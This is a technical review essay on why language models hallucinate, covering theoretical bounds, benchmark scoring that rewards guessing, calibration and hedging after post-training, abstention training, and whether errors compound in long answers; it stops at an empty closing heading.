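*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models state guesses as fact. It defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and argues that a base model will produce some even if all its training text is true.

Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of recognising whether a statement is valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements, $E$ the set of plausible false ones, $p$ the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ the model's distribution. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement $x$ if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from $p$, and the other half are false ones drawn at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands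 for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model writes falsehoods, then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training text.

Both kinds of classifier error imply that the model writes falsehoods. The classifier accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so if it accepts a tenth of all false statements, the model writes falsehoods at least a tenth of the time. Rejecting valid statements implies falsehoods less directly. The rejected statements have the same total probability in the model as in the training text, to within $\delta$. The valid ones contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to the model's total, so false ones must make up the rest.

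Suppose someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. It misclassifies only the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is ½, while $\delta$ is 0. The bound therefore implies that the model's error rate is at least 99.7 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7 per cent.

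A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its $\delta$ would be large because the training text mostly contains other things. Pretraining tends to push $\delta$ towards zero, because if the total probability of the accepted statements were too high or too low, rescaling that probability would lower the training loss. The bound therefore applies to well-calibrated base models, and post-training can escape it by making the model less well calibrated.

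For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the number that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many are missing from it. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts several error terms from this figure, the largest of which is $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. This term is 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million. With a million examples, the theorem therefore guarantees a minimum error rate of only about 8 per cent.

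The proof does not depend on the order in which a model generates text. The same bound would apply to a masked diffusion model fitted to the same text, so these falsehoods are training-induced errors, not generation errors.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make the stronger claim that every model must hallucinate. They imagine a list of all possible models and construct a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on. But they count every answer except the correct one as a hallucination, even "I don't know". The proof therefore shows only that no model can answer every question correctly, and a model could still avoid stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, would never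 hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

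$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

A guess with probability $q$ of being right has a positive expected score exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives this as 2, which is an error.) A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so it is better to abstain and score 0. Without the penalty, the same guess scores 0.3 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining.

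| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score, 30% chance of being right | Expected score, 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Of ten popular benchmarks that researchers examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

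In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard.

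The experiment shows that ordinary benchmarks penalise a useful safeguard, but not how much of today's guessing they caused. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring systems. Reinforcement learning also directly encourages guessing whenever it rewards correct answers and treats abstentions as failures.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

A penalty in the prompt can only help if models take it into account. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 checkpoints from the post-training of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and on several other open models. The prompts stated the threshold and offered matching partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as the penalty. Some prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

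| Share of questions on which the model abstained | Rule alone, t = 0.5 | Rule alone, t = 0.9 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.5 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

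The extra line had a large effect on abstention, while the threshold had almost none. With the rule alone, the 12 checkpoints abstained slightly less often when the threshold was higher, although following the rule would have meant abstaining more often. At $t = 0.75$, all of them would have scored better by never answering. An evaluator who looked only at abstention rates might think the models were following the rule, when most of the abstention came from the mention of "I abstain".

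One possible explanation is that the models lacked a good estimate of how likely they were to be right. Moon gave them that probability and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold for answering and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored much higher, at 0.46, but when it had to answer the questions itself, raising the threshold still had little effect on how often it abstained.

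Larger models respond more to the threshold; according to Moon, the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often as it rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they too would have scored better by never answering. So adding a penalty to existing benchmarks would reveal a weakness in current models, but wouldn't remove it without further training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes of a similar scoring rule that an incentive doesn't guarantee that a model can accurately estimate its own chance of success.

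### What post-training does to confidence

Researchers have suspected for several years that post-training harms calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, in charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it became less so after reinforcement learning. However, Moon recounts that in 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single setting, the temperature.

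Temperature scaling divides all the model's log-odds by the same number, called the temperature. Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.70 and is right 70 per cent of the time. If training doubles its log-odds, the probability becomes 0.84 but the choice stays the same, so the model is overconfident but no less accurate. Setting the temperature to 2 restores the original probability. When a model has this fault, its probabilities are still a good guide to which answers are likely to be right, but they are too extreme.

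Moon found this pattern in newer models. From SFT to preference training, average confidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points relative to accuracy, which hardly changed. The increase appeared in all four families, and adjusting the temperature removed nearly all of it. Preference training had made the probabilities more extreme, consistent with the larger leads Yao and colleagues measured in their study of sycophancy. The models' scores under the stated rule improved at the same stage, so preference training did not make them worse at deciding when to answer.

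Hedging can increase at this stage too. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 image descriptions, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". The claims stayed the same, but three AI judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, gave the altered descriptions significantly higher scores. Because the researchers made both changes together, we can't tell how much of the increase came from hedging.

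In a larger set of responses that AI judges had compared, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and "seems to be" became 4.1 times as common. The model had learned a style that the judges preferred and could use it regardless of its confidence about the image. Liang and colleagues then labelled the pairs by how many of the internal features active in a response were also active for the image. Models trained on these labels hallucinated less than models trained on the judges' preferences.

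A hedge can also indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) searched the reasoning of models during reinforcement learning for phrases that predicted failure. When Qwen3-4B trained on a mixture of mathematics and general questions, these phrases included "a more fitting answer" and "after careful consideration", which appeared on trivia questions as the model reconsidered and abandoned an answer. Attempts containing the failure phrases from this run succeeded only 10.8 per cent of the time. Wang and Chen treat the phrases as markers of failure, not causes, and some of the phrases express second thoughts more than uncertainty.

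Reinforcement learning did little to fix the problem, because the model rarely succeeded after writing a failure phrase and so had few good examples to learn from. Wang and Chen retrieved pretraining documents that contained the failure phrases, continued next-token training on those documents, and ran reinforcement learning again. The success rate after a failure phrase rose to 17.6 per cent in the Qwen3-4B run.

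### Does the hedge have to come before the answer?

A model that writes "I'm fairly sure that 17 × 24 is" must choose the hedge before it has written the product. If it has not yet worked out the product, it can judge only how well it usually does on such sums. *CALIBER* (2026) expresses this as a difference between two probabilities. For a question $x$, written reasoning $z$, answer $\hat{y}$ and correctness $c$,

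$$P(c = 1 \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

A model can estimate the chance that it will answer a question correctly, or the chance that a particular answer is correct given the reasoning that led to it. It could be perfectly calibrated on the first and still miss an error that is obvious once it has written out the calculation.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after answering, using 1,800 questions in each subject. Confidence stated afterwards was better calibrated in nearly every case. The improvement was usually small but was largest in mathematics, where the working gives a model the most to check. Only the models' access to their own answers changed, so the miscalibration that answering first removed is a generation error. Some miscalibration remained in every subject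 even after answering, so the order of writing can't explain all of it.

Moon's results support the same conclusion. A version of OLMo 3 fine-tuned to decide immediately whether to answer did almost as well as a rule based on the original model's estimate, made before answering, of whether it knew the answer. The fine-tuned model trailed that rule by at most 0.022 points per question, but it trailed a rule based on the original model's assessment of its finished answer by 0.033 to 0.068 points.

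*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) looked for the internal source of the confidence that a model states after answering. Changing the model's internal state just after the answer affected the stated confidence. Changing the state just before the answer did not, although that state directly produces the answer's first token. Models therefore seem to assess a finished answer separately from producing it, but the experiment doesn't show how they generate a hedge that comes before the answer.

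Evidence from fine-tuning gives less support for putting the hedge last. Eikema and colleagues trained models either to hedge within a sentence, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director", or to add a separate sentence such as "It is very likely" after the answer. Hedges within the sentence, which came before the answer in their examples, matched the models' confidence better, with faithfulness scores of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.59 to 0.73 for hedges at the end. The researchers suggest that hedges within the sentence may be easier to learn because they are more natural. A fairer test of order would use the same words in both positions.

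The chain rule of probability explains how a hedge placed before the answer can still be faithful when the model can answer without intermediate steps. Suppose the model would name one director 60 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. It can begin 60 per cent of its replies with "It is likely that", always followed by the first name, and 25 per cent with "It is unlikely that", always followed by the second. The hedge then narrows down the answer before the model writes it. This doesn't help with a sum the model has yet to work out.

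### Training models to hedge and to abstain

Eikema and colleagues developed Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model on its own answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions from PopQA and measured how often the other answers agreed with each one. They then added a hedge that matched the level of agreement, such as "possible" for 40 to 55 per cent or "very likely" for 80 to 90 per cent, and fine-tuned the model on the edited answers. For OLMo 2 13B, faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA and to nearly the same level on two other sets of questions, while accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

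Faithful Uncertainty Tuning can teach a model to admit when it is guessing. It needs no correct answers for training, which makes it easier to apply, but without them it cannot teach the model to recognise a mistake that it makes consistently. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will learn to express certainty in that answer.

Another approach uses correct answers to reward models for stating their confidence accurately. For example, training could subtract from the reward the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time would lose 0.21 on average by stating 0.3 and 0.57 by stating 0.9, so it does best by stating its actual chance of being right. But when Moon used this kind of training on OLMo 3, two of the three resulting models stated 29 per cent for nearly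 every answer. This reduced their overconfidence but didn't help users judge which answers to trust. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain according to a threshold in the prompt. Earlier attempts failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a standard training step. The algorithm samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the responses are right and half are wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, which become +1 and −1. With a threshold of 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, but they also become +1 and −1, so the model can't learn from the larger penalty. The penalty survives only in groups that contain right answers,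 wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training, so that very large penalties would not make training unstable. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it abstained on from about 19 per cent to about 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from 68 to 81 per cent. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy still fell short of the 90 per cent requested. Its calibration was comparable to that of a model trained with RLCR, a method that Mehul Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025 to reward accurate statements of confidence.

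Learned abstention can be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 by supervised fine-tuning on examples with two penalty thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9, and the model answered only 1 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.75. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered more than 93 per cent. The model that He and colleagues trained may be more robust, because they used reinforcement learning with thresholds across the range from 0 to 0.9.

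A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead of relying on the model to decide whether to answer. Moon had models answer every question, asked them in a new conversation whether each answer was correct, and used labelled examples to convert their replies into realistic probabilities. A program then withheld any answer whose probability was below the threshold. At $t = 0.5$ the program let through 46 per cent of the answers, 71 per cent of which were correct. This method scored better than the "I abstain" instruction for all 12 checkpoints, mainly because the models answered only 7 per cent of questions under that instruction. However, it depends on having suitable labelled examples. When Moon used examples from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to set the probabilities for PopQA, the program let through too many wrong answers at $t = 0.75$ and scored worse than a model that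 never answered.

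## Do errors compound as an answer gets longer?

A long answer offers more chances to go wrong than a short one, and a model that has made one mistake often makes more. But the best-known argument that errors must ruin long answers rests on three assumptions, and experiments contradict all of them. Some of these departures from the assumptions make long answers more reliable than the argument predicts, and others make them less reliable. According to learning theory, writing from left to right doesn't by itself make errors grow with length. They can grow when no model of the chosen kind matches the training text exactly and training settles on a poor approximation.

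### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that errors compound as an answer gets longer. He did so on 24 March 2023 at *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a debate held by New York University's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. In later slides, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) assumes that every token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposes systems that search for the output that best meets an objective.

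If $p = 1 - e$ is the chance of getting one step right, the chance of no error after $t$ steps is $p^t$. To find the length at which success falls to some level $s$, set $p^t = s$ and take logarithms:

$$t \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50 per cent chance of success, $t = \ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Chance of 1,000 steps without error |
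|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 90% |

The same formula also gives reason for hope, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. When $p$ is close to 1, that length is about $0.69/(1-p)$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that going from 99 to 99.5 per cent accuracy looks like a small gain on a single-step test but doubles the length of task a model can finish. So even if the formula were exactly right, it would set no fixed limit on length.

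### Testing the assumptions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that the formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption, since a version of the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* includes the words "assuming independence of errors".

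The error rate is unlikely to be constant from token to token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, because the rest of the answer depends on them. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, the chance of success becomes

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

An answer of 1,000 tokens with a 1 per cent error rate at every token would almost never be correct. If only 20 of the tokens had that error rate and the rest had a rate of 0.001 per cent, the answer would be correct 81 per cent of the time. Long answers are therefore much more reliable when errors are concentrated in a few tokens, but the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length if the number of error-prone tokens grows in proportion to it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) also concludes, from a theoretical analysis, that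 the build-up of errors depends on the task. The accumulated error has an upper bound when output tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, and a lower bound when they depend on many distant tokens.

The first objection was to the assumption that models never recover from errors. In a LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter noted that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end up right, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another replied that recovery should depend on the training data. The internet contains many small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so a model can learn to recover from them. It contains fewer examples of people catching mistakes in work they normally do in private, such as drafting a scientific paper.

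*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) directly measured how often models recover from an error. The researchers took reasoning that had led a model to a correct answer, altered one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. A judge model classified 45 per cent of the continuations as reaching the right answer without mentioning the error, 27 per cent as correcting it openly and 28 per cent as reaching a wrong answer. A simpler rule-based count put the share of wrong answers at 43 per cent. By either count, more than half of the continuations reached the right answer, whereas the formula assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong.

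Those errors came from the researchers, though, and a model may be less likely to reject its own mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to recover from errors by inserting artificial ones into reasoning and training the models to correct them. The models improved little, even on simple tasks, and often repeated their own errors even after detecting them. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the artificial errors and those the models make themselves. This may explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, teaches self-correction better.

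Miranda proposes replacing the formula with a process that moves between being on track and off track. If a model goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step and gets back on track with probability $r$, the chance that it is on track after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^t$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, this levels off at 91 per cent instead of falling to zero. It suits tasks where only the final answer matters. A proof or program that must be correct in every line benefits only if the model or a person goes back and repairs the faulty line.

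### A sharper fall than the formula predicts

On tasks with one correct output, reliability can fall faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on repetitive problems without tools. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols used in quantum mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

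If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, accuracy would have declined exponentially with length. The data rejected that pattern on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed, with the characteristic length ranging from 7 to 344 positions. Hou and colleagues fitted the curves with

$$P(\text{all correct}) = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

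Here $N$ is the length, $\beta_0$ is a basic error rate, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the rate grows with each extra position. When $\alpha = 1$, the formula reduces to the exponential decline. The fitted values of $\alpha$ were only 1.003 to 1.10, but even a value slightly above 1 matters when $N$ is large, as an example with $\beta_0 = 0.001$ shows.

| Length | α = 1 | α = 1.03 |
|---|---|---|
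| 25 | 98% | 95% |
| 50 | 95% | 81% |
| 100 | 90% | 15% |
| 150 | 86% | practically 0 |

Three other curves fitted about as well, so the data establish the collapse but not this particular formula.

Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but they leave the mechanism open. The score counts only flawless answers, so nothing after the first error can lower it, and mistakes in the answer causing further mistakes cannot explain the curve. The risk of a *first* error must have been higher in longer answers, and independent errors would produce the same curve if their rate rose with length. Mistakes in the reasoning before the answer could still have contributed, as could earlier problems in the same reply, since each prompt contained ten. Answers within a reply did tend to be right or wrong together. In the multiplication task, accuracy varied between replies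 about five times as much as it would have if the answers had been independent.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by controlling which errors a model had in its context. Their task required no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the user gave one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

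They scored each run in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest total follows correctly from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. A mistake therefore lowers task accuracy at that turn and every later one, but lowers turn accuracy only at the turn where it occurs.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have reached that point only at turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge. The models made almost no errors when looking up numbers or adding pairs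 of them as separate tasks. Keeping a running total was harder, and accuracy declined slowly even when the user supplied the numbers.

Turn accuracy also fell as the conversations went on, which could be due to the growing length of the context or the mistakes accumulating in it. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline from the first turn with an error-free history must come from length, and any further decline at turn 100 when the history contains errors must come from those errors.

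Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, and it dropped further with every increase in the share of wrong replies. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from next-token training, which teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. A model uses the same ability when it picks up a task from examples in the prompt.

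Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. They still became less accurate as the share of errors in that history rose.

Self-conditioning explains why one mistake leads to a run of them, but not why the first arrives as early as it does, because until then the model's own history contains no errors. In a task where people can tolerate or repair an occasional slip, these runs may matter more than when the first mistake occurs.

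Other studies show that models differ in how strongly their own earlier answers affect them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on each problem with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro largely did best on the same problems in both cases, with a correlation of 0.73 after two wrong answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was 0.30 after two wrong answers and about zero after ten, so the errors did not lower its accuracy evenly across problems.

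A model's earlier answers can also influence its replies to different questions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn and measured how far it shifted the answer to a second question. The study also steered the models along an internal direction, and the same step pushed the second answer the opposite way on 0 to 21 per cent of questions in three base models and on 14 to 49 per cent in their instruction-tuned versions. Post-training therefore seems to change how a model uses what it has already written.

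### Why were reasoning models immune?

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before each reply. Self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the immunity may come from the software that runs the conversation, which deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and keeps only the replies, so the model works out each turn with less of the earlier text. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

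The researchers' other tests don't settle the matter. Gemma 3 models, prompted to reason step by step, still showed self-conditioning. But their earlier reasoning stayed in the context, so they differed from the Qwen3 models in both training and context. When the researchers deleted the earlier reasoning, the prompted models stopped reasoning because they copied the format of their previous replies. Separating the explanations would require changing training and context one at a time.

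| Model and context | Prediction if reinforcement learning protects | Prediction if deleting earlier reasoning protects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, earlier reasoning deleted | Immune | Immune | Immune |
| Reinforcement learning, faulty earlier reasoning kept | Immune | Affected | Not tested |
| No such training, earlier reasoning deleted | Affected | Immune | Models stopped reasoning |
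| No such training, faulty earlier reasoning kept | Affected | Affected | Affected |

The two middle rows would distinguish between the two factors, though both might contribute. For the third row, developers could use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to reason afresh at every turn, which would stop it from copying the format of its earlier replies.

Limiting how much of its past a model can read helps without new training. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma 3 12B's context, it kept adding correctly for longer, and shorter windows worked better. Older turns can be dropped in this task because the model is keeping a running total and needs only the latest value from its earlier replies. A shorter window also shortens the context, which alone may explain some of the gain.

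The immunity may not extend to harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10 to 20 per cent, and the new attempts contained errors similar in structure to the old ones. This happened even when a model had successfully checked the earlier attempt. The failed attempts contained faulty reasoning, whereas the Qwen3 models had only wrong totals in their context. The result therefore fits the idea that deleting earlier reasoning protects a model, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to test it.

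Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested this way could add more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all four, but these 2025 results still count against LeCun's prediction. If errors were independent, GPT-5's score would imply an accuracy of about 99.99 per cent per addition, and even higher per token, since each addition takes several tokens.

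The running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. They caution that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of opinion.

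### Different parts of a task fail in different ways

A single accuracy score can combine several kinds of failure. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, with thinking mode off, and scored each part of its replies separately. For every record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, and recognise whether the code had appeared before. Serval measured the probability of a first error of each kind at each step, so earlier errors of the same kind do not affect the figures.

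The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. The error rate for copying and adding stayed between about 0.4 and 0.5 per cent per step, though a modest rise is possible. The error rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19 per cent per step in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second. Duplicates that had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to recognise late in the run. The increase came from duplicates 150 or 300 steps apart, which could occur only later, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats. Errors increased because later comparisons were harder, with more stored codes to confuse, and not because time alone made the model worse at everything.

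Serval then added 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each new count was still one more than the last, so this isn't self-conditioning. The error made every later count wrong but didn't make the model worse at counting. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

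A block of irrelevant text before each record also made the counter fail in all 20 runs, but affected copying and adding much less. So a developer who adds text to help a model with one part of a long task may make the model worse at another.

Long factual answers raise a further difficulty because later claims may simply be harder. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in such answers and estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from beginning to end. The table gives the results for three Qwen3 models on one set of questions. Its final column is calculated from the other two.

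| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% |

The relative increase in unsupported claims as an answer gets longer grows with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. But the largest model still makes far fewer unsupported claims than the smallest, even at the end of its answers.

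Unsupported claims also cluster. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the one before it was unsupported, and in the 8-billion-parameter model 1.71 times. Chakrabarti found the pattern even within answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, so differences in difficulty between topics can't fully explain it. The pattern could still arise because a model starts with well-known facts and moves on to obscure ones.

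Chakrabarti argues that the errors arise when the model commits to one token among several candidates, and tests this by intervening during generation. The method compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model, the oracle. It makes tokens less likely if the gap between the two models' probabilities is unusual, while keeping the average gap the same. This removed 35 to 74 per cent of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The clustering may therefore be partly a generation error, but the oracle also supplies information about which tokens are implausible, which would help a model that lacked the relevant knowledge too.

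### Exposure bias

Self-conditioning is related to an older idea called exposure bias. Under teacher forcing, a model always continues correct text, but during generation it continues its own. Once it makes a mistake, its context is unlike any it trained on, so it may do worse and make another. Cars trained to drive by copying people have the same problem. Good drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so a car that drifts slightly has few examples of how to recover.

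In exposure bias, errors compound because the context is unfamiliar, so training on more of the model's own mistakes should help. Self-conditioning can occur even in a familiar context, because a model trained on many error-filled documents may continue one with more errors. Training on more such text would not help unless it also showed the errors being corrected.

Exposure bias has prompted new training methods since 2015, but researchers still disagree about how much it matters in practice (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*). Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, looked for it in distillation, where a small student model learns from reasoning written by a larger teacher. They compared the student's token predictions on the teacher's text with its predictions on its own text, and found that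 the two diverged more as the text got longer. This shows that the student's text increasingly differs from the teacher's, but some of the difference may be style rather than error.

Having the student write the text and the teacher grade it creates the opposite problem, because the teacher has to judge unfamiliar and often faulty reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore let the student write until the teacher assigns a step too low a probability, then have the teacher continue from the last sound step. The student then trains on its own mistake followed by the teacher's correction. This improved performance on reasoning tasks by about 3 per cent on average. Exposure bias appears to be worth reducing, but a gain of that size is weak evidence that it causes most reasoning errors.

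### What learning theory says about the cause

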